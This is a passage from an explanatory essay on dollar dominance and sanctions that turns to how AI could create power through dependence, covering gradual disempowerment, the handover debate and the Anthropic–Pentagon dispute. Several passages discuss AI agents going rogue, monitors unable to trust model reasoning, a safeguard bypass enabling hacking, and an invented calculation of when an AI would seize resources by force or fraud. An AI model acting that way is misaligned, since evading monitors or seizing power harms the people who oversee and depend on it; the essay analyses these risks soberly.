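which stays positive as long as *L*/*A* is less than *a*/*l*. A country that owns 100 and owes 120 still comes out 1.4 ahead each year if it earns 5 per cent and pays 3.

In a 2007 study, the economists Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Hélène Rey estimated that between 1952 and 2004 the United States earned an average of 5.7 per cent a year after inflation on its foreign assets and paid 3.6 per cent on its foreign liabilities. At those rates, it could owe up to 58 per cent more than it owned abroad without losing money. By the end of 2024 it owned about $36 trillion abroad and owed about $62 trillion, or 72 per cent more. At the earlier rates, it would earn $2.05 trillion a year and pay out $2.23 trillion, a net loss.

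The gap between what Americans earned abroad and what foreigners earned in America may have been smaller than estimated. Stephanie Curcuru, Tomas Dvorak and Francis Warnock found in 2008 that it nearly vanished for shares and bonds once they used consistent data. Part of it was also an ordinary reward for risk, because Americans bought foreign companies while foreigners bought safe American bonds. Andrew Atkeson, Jonathan Heathcote and Fabrizio Perri later argued that the privilege ended after 2007, when American shares rose so fast that foreigners earned more on their American investments than Americans earned abroad.

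A narrower measure is the convenience yield, the interest that investors give up because a bond is safe and easy to sell. The European Central Bank's yearly review, *The international role of the euro, June 2026* (2026), put it at about 1.9 percentage points for US Treasury bonds in 2025, compared with 0.9 for German government bonds. If the US figure applied to all the roughly $9 trillion of Treasuries that foreigners held, the American government would save about $170 billion a year in interest. But Prasad shows that other measures of the convenience yield on long-term Treasuries have fallen in recent years, one of them to below zero.

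The privilege also has costs. Foreign demand for dollars pushes up the exchange rate, which makes American exports more expensive and hurts manufacturers. In a crisis, the safe American bonds that foreigners hold keep their value, while the riskier assets that Americans hold abroad lose value. Gourinchas and Rey called this an "exorbitant duty" and estimated that it cost the United States nearly a fifth of a year's national income in the crisis of 2007–09. But the United States bears these costs whether or not it imposes sanctions, much as Britain had already paid for its navy for other reasons when it used the fleet to put pressure on other countries.

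### How a payment comes under American law

Suppose an Indian refiner owes a trader in Dubai $10 million for oil. The refiner's bank in Mumbai keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York, and the trader's bank in Dubai keeps a dollar account at another New York bank. The Mumbai bank sends its New York bank a payment instruction, probably through SWIFT. That bank takes $10 million out of the Mumbai bank's account and pays the other New York bank, which adds it to the Dubai bank's account.

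The oil, the buyer and the seller never came near the United States, but the payment passed between two banks that must obey American law. A foreign bank that hides a sanctioned customer's name from those banks can be prosecuted. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to moving billions of dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It paid almost $9 billion and lost the right to clear some dollar payments for a year.

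The United States can also threaten to close a foreign bank's New York accounts over business that involved no dollars. In December 2023 President Biden authorised this penalty for banks that helped to finance Russia's arms industry. Within weeks, banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates were delaying or refusing Russian payments, including some in yuan. The United States had made banks in countries that had not joined its sanctions turn away business they wanted, and it gave up almost nothing to do so.

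### Freezing Russia's reserves

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within four days, the United States, the European Union and several allies had barred dealings with Russia's central bank, freezing around $300 billion of the country's roughly $640 billion in reserves.

Russia had prepared for American sanctions by selling dollars, which made up only about a tenth of its reserves by the time its assets were frozen. But it had put much of the money into euros, so most of the frozen assets were in Europe, chiefly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions. Only about $5 billion was in the United States. The reserves Russia could still use were mainly gold and yuan.

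The rouble lost over a third of its value in two weeks. The central bank raised its main interest rate to 20 per cent and stopped people from taking money out of the country. By May the rouble was stronger than before the invasion, because Russia was still selling oil and gas. Russia also began trading more in yuan, whose share of payments for Russian exports rose from under 1 per cent in early 2022 to about a third by the end of 2023.

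Western governments were more cautious about taking the money outright. In 2024 they agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and to repay the loan from the profits on the frozen assets. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite, but it chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of using the assets themselves. Belgium feared it would be liable if Russia sued, and the ECB had warned that confiscation could discourage other countries from holding euros.

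### Why others might leave, or stay

Jacob Lew, then the American treasury secretary, warned in 2016 that overusing sanctions could drive business away from the dollar. His reasoning can be put as a simple comparison. Let *g* be the yearly advantage of holding dollars over the best alternative, as a percentage of the sum held. Let *q* be the chance in any year that Washington freezes the money, and *h* the percentage of its value that a freeze would cost. A government keeps its dollars as long as

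*g* ≥ *qh*.

In an invented example where *g* is 1 and *h* is 50, a government leaves only if it puts *q*, the chance of a freeze, above 2 per cent a year. Norway would stay, but China might leave. Once the most nervous governments have gone, the market for dollars is a little thinner. If that lowers *g* to 0.8, the threshold falls to 1.6 per cent and a few more governments leave. On this view, each use of the dollar as a weapon raises some government's estimate of *q* and so risks prompting more departures.

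Skeptics argue that the dollar has no good alternative. The issuers of the euro, the yen and the pound all joined the sanctions on Russia, so moving into those currencies hardly lowers *q*. The Chinese government restricts the exchange of yuan and the movement of money across the country's borders, which makes the yuan hard to use in an emergency. Bertaut and colleagues add that countries with some military ties to the United States hold about three-quarters of the safe American assets owned by foreign governments, and these countries have little reason to fear a freeze.

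### What central banks have done

According to the IMF, the dollar's share of central banks' currency reserves fell from 71 per cent in 2000 to 64 per cent in 2007, long before Russia's reserves were frozen. It was 58 per cent in both 2022 and 2024. The IMF's revised figure for the first quarter of 2026 is 57.18 per cent.

Small movements in the dollar's share of reserves can be misleading. If a central bank holds $60 and euros worth $40, and the euro rises by 10 per cent, the dollar's share drops from 60 to 57.7 per cent although the bank has sold nothing. In the second quarter of 2025, the reported share fell by 1.47 points, and Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, calculated for the IMF that exchange rates explained 92 per cent of the fall.

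In the newest IMF figures, published on 30 September 2026, price changes had the opposite effect, making the dollar's decline look smaller. The dollar's share slipped to 56.70 per cent in the second quarter and the euro's rose to 20.6 per cent, its highest since 2014, according to ПРАЙМ's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%* (2026). Euro assets lost value during the quarter, while American bonds gained. NEWSru.co.il's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that the bank's analysts corrected for this and found that the dollar's share fell by 0.94 percentage points, about twice the official fall. They estimated that central banks bought about $220 billion of euro assets and sold a net $8 billion of dollar assets.

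This is the best evidence so far of a real shift, though it covers only three months and Bank of America had already been predicting a weaker dollar. Central banks sold about a thousandth of the dollars in reserve, so they were putting new money elsewhere more than selling dollars they already held. They were also choosing the currency that most of Russia's frozen money is in, so fear of sanctions is an unlikely motive.

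Distrust of American policy is a better explanation. The ECB found that the dollar fell and American borrowing costs rose when Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025, and again when he threatened Europe over Greenland and his Justice Department sent subpoenas to the Federal Reserve. In most earlier scares, investors bought dollars for safety. If America's allies hold most official dollar reserves, threatening them may endanger the currency more than punishing enemies does.

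Surveys suggest that the shift could continue. In a poll of ninety central banks and state wealth funds, more planned to cut their dollar holdings over the next decade than to raise them (Mann, 2026, *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars*). But they may not act on these plans. In an earlier survey that the ECB cites, over two-thirds of the central banks that took geopolitical risk into account had not changed the currencies they invested in.

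Governments also no longer put most of their new foreign assets into reserves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), Brad Setser and Alex Etra show that China's state banks report $3.3 trillion in foreign assets, almost as much as its central bank. About 70 per cent of the commercial banks' foreign-currency assets abroad are in dollars, compared with 55 per cent of China's official reserves in 2019, the last year for which it disclosed the figure. The United States could freeze a state bank's dollars as easily as a central bank's, so China evidently does not consider dollars too dangerous to hold.

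### Gold

Foreign sanctions cannot freeze gold that a country keeps in its own vaults. Central banks bought over 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024 and about 850 in 2025. By the end of 2025, gold made up 27 per cent of official reserves and US Treasuries 22 per cent. Most of the rise in gold's share came from its price, which had roughly doubled in two years. At the price of late 2023, gold's share would have been 16 per cent and that of Treasuries 26 per cent.

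The list of gold buyers only partly fits the sanctions argument. China has bought more than 350 tonnes since the invasion of Ukraine, but Poland, which has far more reason to fear Russia than US sanctions, has bought 320. Bertaut and colleagues cite research by Colin Weiss, who found that countries buying gold had generally not reduced their dollar holdings. The exceptions were China, Russia and Turkey, which had all been in disputes with Washington.

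Gold also earns no interest, and a government usually has to sell it before it can pay for imports. Turkey sold or lent out about 130 tonnes in 2026 to defend its currency and pay for energy during the Iran war.

### Paying in yuan

According to Prasad, the yuan's share of international payments through SWIFT peaked at 4 per cent in 2023 and has since slipped to 3, while the dollar's is 59 per cent, excluding payments within the euro area. These figures miss some of the yuan's use because China's own Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) can bypass SWIFT. Prasad doubts they miss much, since most of China's big trading partners still use SWIFT.

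Other projects are smaller or unfinished. China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia take part in mBridge, a platform for settling payments in central banks' digital currencies. India has proposed linking the digital currencies of the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. Trump has threatened the group with 100 per cent tariffs if it creates a rival to the dollar.

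However, a sanctioned country needs only one bank that will take its money and has no dollar business to lose, not a rival that the whole world uses. After the United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun in 2012 for dealing with Iran, the bank went on handling payments for much of the trade between China and Iran. CIPS can serve the same purpose on a larger scale. The ECB reports that CIPS activity rose by more than a third around the outbreak of the Iran war in 2026, and that some ships reportedly paid in yuan or crypto-assets to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The dollar can therefore remain dominant while sanctions lose some of their force against the countries Washington most wants to punish. Banks with dollar business to protect will still obey, as the Chinese banks did in the winter of 2023–24.

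### Stablecoins and AI computing

Stablecoins may also bring the dollar more users. These are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. When someone in Nigeria buys $100 of tokens, the issuer typically puts the money into short-term American government debt. The buyer can hold a form of dollars without an American bank account, and the US Treasury gets another lender. The issuer can also freeze tokens at Washington's request.

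Dollar stablecoins were worth about $220 billion in April 2025, less than 1 per cent of the Treasury debt then outstanding. Bertaut and colleagues note that people in some developing countries seem to use them in place of dollar banknotes, which adds no new demand for dollars. Sanctioned countries can issue tokens too. A stablecoin tied to the rouble appeared in January 2025 to help money move in and out of Russia.

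An essay in Project Syndicate (2026) suggests that AI could strengthen the dollar much as oil did. Oil exporters have priced their product in dollars since the 1970s and often invested the proceeds in the United States. If companies everywhere come to rely on computing power from American suppliers, they will need dollars to pay for it. AI agents that buy services autonomously may pay in dollar stablecoins, whose issuers then buy Treasury bills. The essay says no government is directing this process, and it urges Asian countries to build their own data centres and digital payment systems.

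The argument is plausible but still mostly a forecast. Computing is easier to sell in other currencies than the comparison with oil implies, because a data centre in Malaysia can charge in ringgit. The AI boom has even helped the euro. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is spending heavily on data centres and raised about €13 billion in euro bonds in 2025, more than any other foreign borrower.

### How long sterling took to fall

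One dominant currency has replaced another only once in modern times. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, but foreigners rarely used the dollar until the First World War left Britain in debt and made the United States a creditor. Barry Eichengreen and Marc Flandreau found that central banks held more dollars than pounds by the mid-1920s, and that the pound regained the lead in the 1930s.

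After 1945 sterling again made up most of the world's currency reserves, largely because Britain had paid for wartime supplies in pounds that it did not let the holders spend freely. The dollar permanently overtook sterling only in the mid-1950s, about eighty years after the American economy had outgrown Britain's.

Britain also used its currency as a weapon when it froze Egypt's sterling accounts in July 1956, months before its own shortage of dollars forced it out of Suez. But war debts and devaluations probably did far more than freezing accounts to drive holders away from sterling. The pound lost 30 per cent of its value against the dollar in 1949 and another 14 per cent in 1967.

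The dollar's share of reserves has fallen by about 0.6 percentage points a year since 2001. At that pace it would drop below half in the late 2030s and take around sixty years to reach the euro's present share. Sterling's history suggests the decline may not stay steady, since sterling held its position for decades and then lost it quickly. It also suggests that the dollar's future depends partly on whether its holders have another currency to move into, as sterling's holders had the dollar. By 1968 Britain could persuade many of sterling's holders to keep their pounds only by guaranteeing the dollar value of most of their holdings against another devaluation.

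## How an AI actor might dominate through dependence, and why some doubt it

The dollar gives Washington power because banks everywhere need it and cannot easily replace it. Some researchers expect AI to create similar dependence in far more areas of life. That power could go to a state with a lead in AI, to a company that owns a very capable system, or to AI systems themselves. The table lists what each case would require and which of those conditions already hold.

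| Step | State with a lead in AI | Company | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its companies make the best models (present) | It sells a model that rivals cannot match (present, but only briefly) | AI takes over work that people did (present, for some tasks) |
| 2 | Other countries come to rely on those models (partly present) | Customers build their work around the model (partly present) | People lose the leverage that being needed gave them (forecast) |
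| 3 | It can cut those countries off (present) | It makes demands, and customers comply (forecast) | Institutions stop serving people (forecast) |
| 4 | They obey it to avoid being cut off (forecast) | Its own government leaves it free to do this (forecast) | People cannot reverse the change (forecast) |

The last step looks weakest in all three cases. A government may give up a service rather than obey, a company has to answer to its own government, and people who notice they are losing power may try to take it back.

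### Cutting off foreign users

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Americans lost access too, because the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

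*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning, some in the middle of a task. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and on 1 July foreign users got Fable back with tighter safeguards.

Officials reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the safeguards that kept users from hacking with the models. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

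Woodward and Rogoyski see this as the closing of a chokepoint, in Farrell and Newman's sense. It shows that the United States can cut other countries off from the models. But Washington made no demands of those countries, so nobody learned whether they would have given in. They also lost the models for less than three weeks and could use others in the meantime.

The episode counts against the idea that an AI company could dominate by itself. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it within hours. The East India Company, by contrast, was able to conquer Bengal partly because news took six months to reach London.

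### What middle powers could do

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that has no developer of the most advanced ("frontier") models but has enough of a market, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how others use them.

Few middle powers could afford to train their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of leading models rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind them. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026.

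They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers in their own countries, and share the cost of larger projects with their neighbours. They also suggest keeping open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run, as a fallback. A guarantee may offer little protection in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because Washington could have denied it the use of GPS.

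An open-weight model kept as a fallback may be better value for a country than a national frontier model. Suppose a country with an income of $1 trillion would lose 2 per cent of it, or $20 billion, if a foreign government cut it off from AI for a year. If the chance of this is 5 per cent a year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. An open-weight model that can do 70 per cent of the work would reduce that loss by $700 million. A national frontier model would save the other $300 million, but would cost far more than that to keep up to date. The fallback also helps in bargaining, since it reduces the harm that a foreign government can threaten from $20 billion to $6 billion.

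*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises the views of the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who thinks the push for AI sovereignty is a mistaken reflex that leaves middle powers on a "permanent periphery". He also thinks they can no longer usefully restrain frontier developers through their own regulations. South Korea's steel mill is a reason for caution about such advice, because it succeeded after the World Bank had told the country not to build it. However, the cost of building competitive AI doubles every year, which was not true of steel mills.

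Some middle powers control things that AI companies need. The Netherlands, for example, could in principle trade access to ASML's chipmaking machines for access to AI models. But the Dutch only partly control access to those machines, because of American pressure on ASML.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without any state, company or AI system setting out to take it. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because they do the work. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

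If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that put AI in charge. States would face the same pressure from their rivals. As wages shrank, people would have less say as consumers over what the economy produced. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often true of governments that rely on oil revenue.

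Suppose that a government gets 80 of every 100 units of revenue from its people's work and spending. If a quarter of them stop working and spending in protest, it loses 20 units, so it would do better to grant a demand that costs 10. If AI companies come to supply 90 of the 100 units, the same protest costs only 2.5 and the government can ignore it. In this invented case, protesters lose their leverage once people supply less than 40 units, even if they can all still vote.

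Soldiers and police matter for a similar reason. The sepoys who mutinied in 1857 nearly ended British rule in northern India. Automated forces that worked as designed would not mutiny, but a state with them could also occupy other countries cheaply, so it would have less need for an informal empire.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies and sharing out the money, would make people depend on the state for their income and so give the state economic leverage over them. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion.

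The claim about labour's share of output concerns the present, but the rest of the argument is a forecast. The argument is also closer to Prebisch's account of unequal trade than to informal empire, because people could lose influence without anyone making them do what they would otherwise refuse. To control people in that sense, AI systems would also need aims of their own and the ability to use people's dependence to pursue those aims.

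### How dependence could reinforce itself

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, explain why people might find it hard to stop relying on AI. AI first handles emails and routine administration, then whole departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI just to keep up. Eventually, switching it off would destroy people's livelihoods, and nobody would have the skills to replace it. Armies would face the same problem, since a force without AI would lose to one that had it.

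In Keohane and Nye's terms, people are sensitive to losing AI if they can still do the work themselves, and vulnerable if they have forgotten how. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) suggests one way an organisation could become vulnerable. If it replaces its junior staff with AI, it saves money at once but stops training the people who would later have had the experience to check and repair the AI's work.

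Dependence does not have to lead to domination. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people often delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules, and argues that the danger becomes existential only if they permanently lose the ability to change them. For example, people could hardly switch off the electricity grids they depend on, but governments still regulate the companies that run them.

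### Whether people might hand over power willingly

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly over whether people should give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, which would be far better than people at almost all mental work. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand over authority, and in many cases should. She attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

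She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Supporters of this view compare it to letting cars drive themselves once they are safer than human drivers. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he had co-written, describes how a handover could happen without anyone intending it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

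Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they were automating much the same work. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him.

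None of these executives defended a general handover, but others doubt that the industry has another plan. Dean Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, gives a name to the belief that AI will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society. Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, rejects that future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who did not want AI to rule but thought it "much better than what I actually fear most", which was everyone dying.

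Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. But Mowshowitz argues that the companies have no workable alternative to handover, and that the only alternative he knows of that is no worse than handover is not building superintelligent AI.

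Amodei's distinction between governing and finishing a task is clear enough when AI drives one car, but less so when it also sets budgets, drafts laws and advises the ministers who vote on them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which could count as delegating a task. People's consent would mean more if they could later withdraw it without serious harm, as France did when it told American forces to leave in 1966.

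### Why AI might spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Organisations can be slow to use what a technology makes possible. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules to slow adoption where mistakes could kill people. They also expect much human work to shift towards supervising AI.

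They cited a survey from August 2024 in which about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 per cent of all working hours. AI was much less capable then, so these figures are a poor guide to the present.

Ball made a newer argument for slow change in a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said that if believers in that consensus had known five or ten years ago what AI could do today, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He conceded that he could be wrong, and that much of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors.

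Low unemployment is weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first, while people still do the tasks that AI cannot, and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. Both sides therefore expect most people to have jobs for a while, but they disagree about what happens after that.

Henry Farrell, who helped develop the theory of chokepoints, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that government will ever stop needing people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they write that even AI with human-level abilities does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a government would still need officials, who could refuse to carry out its orders.

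### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster, with each change making the next more likely and no meaningful opposition. He thinks people would organise against AI, governments would take different paths, and some changes would be reversed. This only partly reassures him, because he expects serious conflict, perhaps before very advanced AI arrives.

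There is already some resistance. Castro cites a 2026 survey by Reuters and Ipsos in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. But people can oppose a data centre and still use AI at work every day. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to object, but think those who hold back from using AI will lose out to competitors who do not. Effective resistance would therefore require laws or international agreements that bind those competitors too.

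### Whether competition prevents capture

A customer with several good suppliers is hard to control. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a memo leaked from Google in 2023 that argued no AI company had a "moat" to keep its rivals from catching up. Open-weight models make customers even harder to control, because a developer cannot take back a model that somebody has already downloaded.

These models are useful but still behind the best. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model called Kimi K3. British and American government researchers tested how well it could break into a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the job once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. Hacking is only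 one skill, but on this evidence a country that had to fall back on Kimi K3 would lose much, but not all, of its capability.

Many open-weight models come from China, and the Chinese government could stop companies there from releasing new ones. A country that uses both American and Chinese models is therefore safer than one that switches from one supplier to the other.

Competition is a good reason to doubt that one company or state will capture everyone else, but it doesn't address the concern of Kulveit and colleagues, who think competition drives companies and governments to replace people with AI. A hundred rival suppliers could make AI cheap and leave workers with less leverage than a single expensive supplier would.

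### Whether an AI that trades would keep the law

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law gives AI systems with their own goals a reason to fight. The law treats AI as property, so people may switch it off or retrain it no matter how well it behaves. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, they would have something to lose, and peaceful trade could be worth more to them than conflict.

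Suppose an AI system gains *v* a year from trading with people, expects this to continue for *n* years, and could instead seize *B* by force or fraud and never trade again. It does better to keep the law if

*vn* ≥ *B*.

If *v* is 5 and *n* is 20, the AI actor gains 100 from trade and has no reason to seize 60. If it later learns to make most of what it used to buy, *v* might fall to 1. Trade would then be worth only 20, so the actor would gain more by seizing 60. The East India Company made a similar choice when it turned from trade to conquest as Mughal power crumbled.

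Even if Salib and Goldstein are right, their argument is mainly a reason not to expect conquest. Informal empires often worked within the law. London's lenders broke no contract when they pushed Argentina into selling its railways. A law-abiding AI system could similarly become a creditor or supplier that nobody dares to offend.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes having AI systems act through a new kind of corporation. In response to the objection that this would speed up human disempowerment, it argues that people would still vote and regulate AI, and that governments could tax AI and give the money to people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters would keep their influence once the state no longer needed them.

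Oil-rich countries offer a rough test of this disagreement. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while taxing its oil companies heavily. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so their government has never had to decide whether to listen to citizens it did not need.

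## Which limits on informal empire would also bind an AI actor

Earlier powers seldom had enough trustworthy people to run another country's affairs. An AI actor could copy its workers, so that limit would matter much less to it. It would still need courts, customers and electricity, which other people often control, and those limits would be harder to escape.

### Staff that can be copied

The Qing dismissed Horatio Nelson Lay for overstepping his authority, and customs staff in Peru ignored the American their president had hired. A power that worked through officials abroad had to find people with the right skills, pay them enough to stay honest, and send inspectors to check on them.

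A company that has trained one competent AI worker can run as many copies as its computers can handle. The research group Epoch AI estimates that nearly 2 billion AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, could soon exist (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That figure is the top of the range and assumes the agents run on cheap models.

AI copies would also make supervision cheaper. An AI monitor could read all of a tax office's files, where a human inspector can check only some. TechSpot reports an OpenAI estimate that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power the models use. Suppose a tax office spends $50 million on 1,000 officials and $6 million on 100 inspectors. If AI copies did the officials' work for $5 million, monitoring them at that 20 per cent rate would cost another $1 million.

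But copies may not be loyal. If each of 1,000 human officials has a 1 per cent chance of taking bribes, about ten probably will. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a model puts some other goal above its orders, either all 1,000 copies have this fault or none do, and a monitor built from the same model may have it too. TechSpot notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all had agents go rogue. Monitors can't rely on an agent's reasoning to learn its motives, because that reasoning doesn't always reflect them accurately, as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. States and companies would therefore still have to worry about loyalty, though an AI system with its own aims might worry less, provided its copies kept those aims.

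Cheaper administration would help formal empires as well. In the invented case, annexation brought in 10 units a year and cost 12, including 3 for administration. If AI cut the cost of administration by nine-tenths, annexation would gain 0.7 units instead of losing 2. A treaty would still gain more, about 2.4 units, because it needs no garrison. AI clerks would not reduce the cost of soldiers, which was the main expense in Upper Burma.

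### Collaborators

Local collaborators did administrative work, knew whom to pay off and whom to fear, and got people to follow orders they would have refused from a foreigner. AI could do much of the administrative work and learn some of what such people know, but it could not easily acquire their authority, since only a country's own parliament can pass its laws.

AI might make suitable collaborators easier to find, though. The ruler in the earlier invented example needed support of 10 to survive alone, but gained 4 from a patron's help and lost 1 by obeying, so had to start with at least 7. If AI staff made the ruler's tax offices and police more effective, and this raised the value of the patron's help to 6, a ruler could start with only 5. The patron would have more candidates to choose from, so each could demand less for cooperating. But if people resented the foreign AI so much that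 the ruler lost 3 by obeying instead of 1, the minimum would go back up to 7.

An AI supplier would also find allies among its customers, as British lenders did among Argentina's exporters. A business that has built its work around a foreign model has good reason to oppose a law that would take it away. These allies can be less help in a dispute with the supplier's own government, as Anthropic found in 2026.

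### Courts and police

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic would not agree, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

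The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 it won in San Francisco, as NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law.

That law covers the risk that somebody might manipulate a product to disrupt its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed such a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas. The majority rejected Anthropic's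 claim that the Pentagon was punishing it for its views on regulation, and held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused to accept a contract term.

Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude if it did not trust the model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Former service secretaries, trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting the company, but they could only try to persuade the judges. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

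Anthropic had some power over the Pentagon, since Claude's restrictions kept military users from doing some things they wanted to do. But the Pentagon responded by excluding the company instead of accepting its terms. When Mir Qasim tried to end the tax advantages of British traders in Bengal, the East India Company went to war with him, whereas Anthropic could only appeal. The ruling in San Francisco shows that courts can also protect a company from its government, but the company has no police of its own to enforce a judgment.

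A state with a lead in AI controls only its own courts, so a foreign government could seize data centres that the state's companies own in its territory, as others once seized oilfields. The leading state could avoid this by running the models at home and selling access over the internet, much as SpaceX serves Ukraine from satellites that Ukraine cannot seize. An AI system would be in a weaker position than a company because the law treats it as property. It would have to hold money through people or firms whose accounts a court could freeze. This legal limit would weaken if courts and police came to rely on AI, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

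### What a cut-off would cost

A supplier's threat to cut off a country is only as strong as the loss it would cause. If a share *d* of the country's output relies on the supplier, a share *u* of that has no substitute, and the cut-off lasts *t* years, the country loses

*d* × *u* × *t*

of a year's output. Suppose that 20 per cent of output relies on one AI supplier.

| Share of that output with no substitute | Loss from a three-month cut-off | Loss from a one-year cut-off |
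|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% of annual output | 8% |
| 20% | 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1% |

The true loss would be larger if the disruption spread to businesses that do not use AI, and smaller if firms made up the lost work afterwards.

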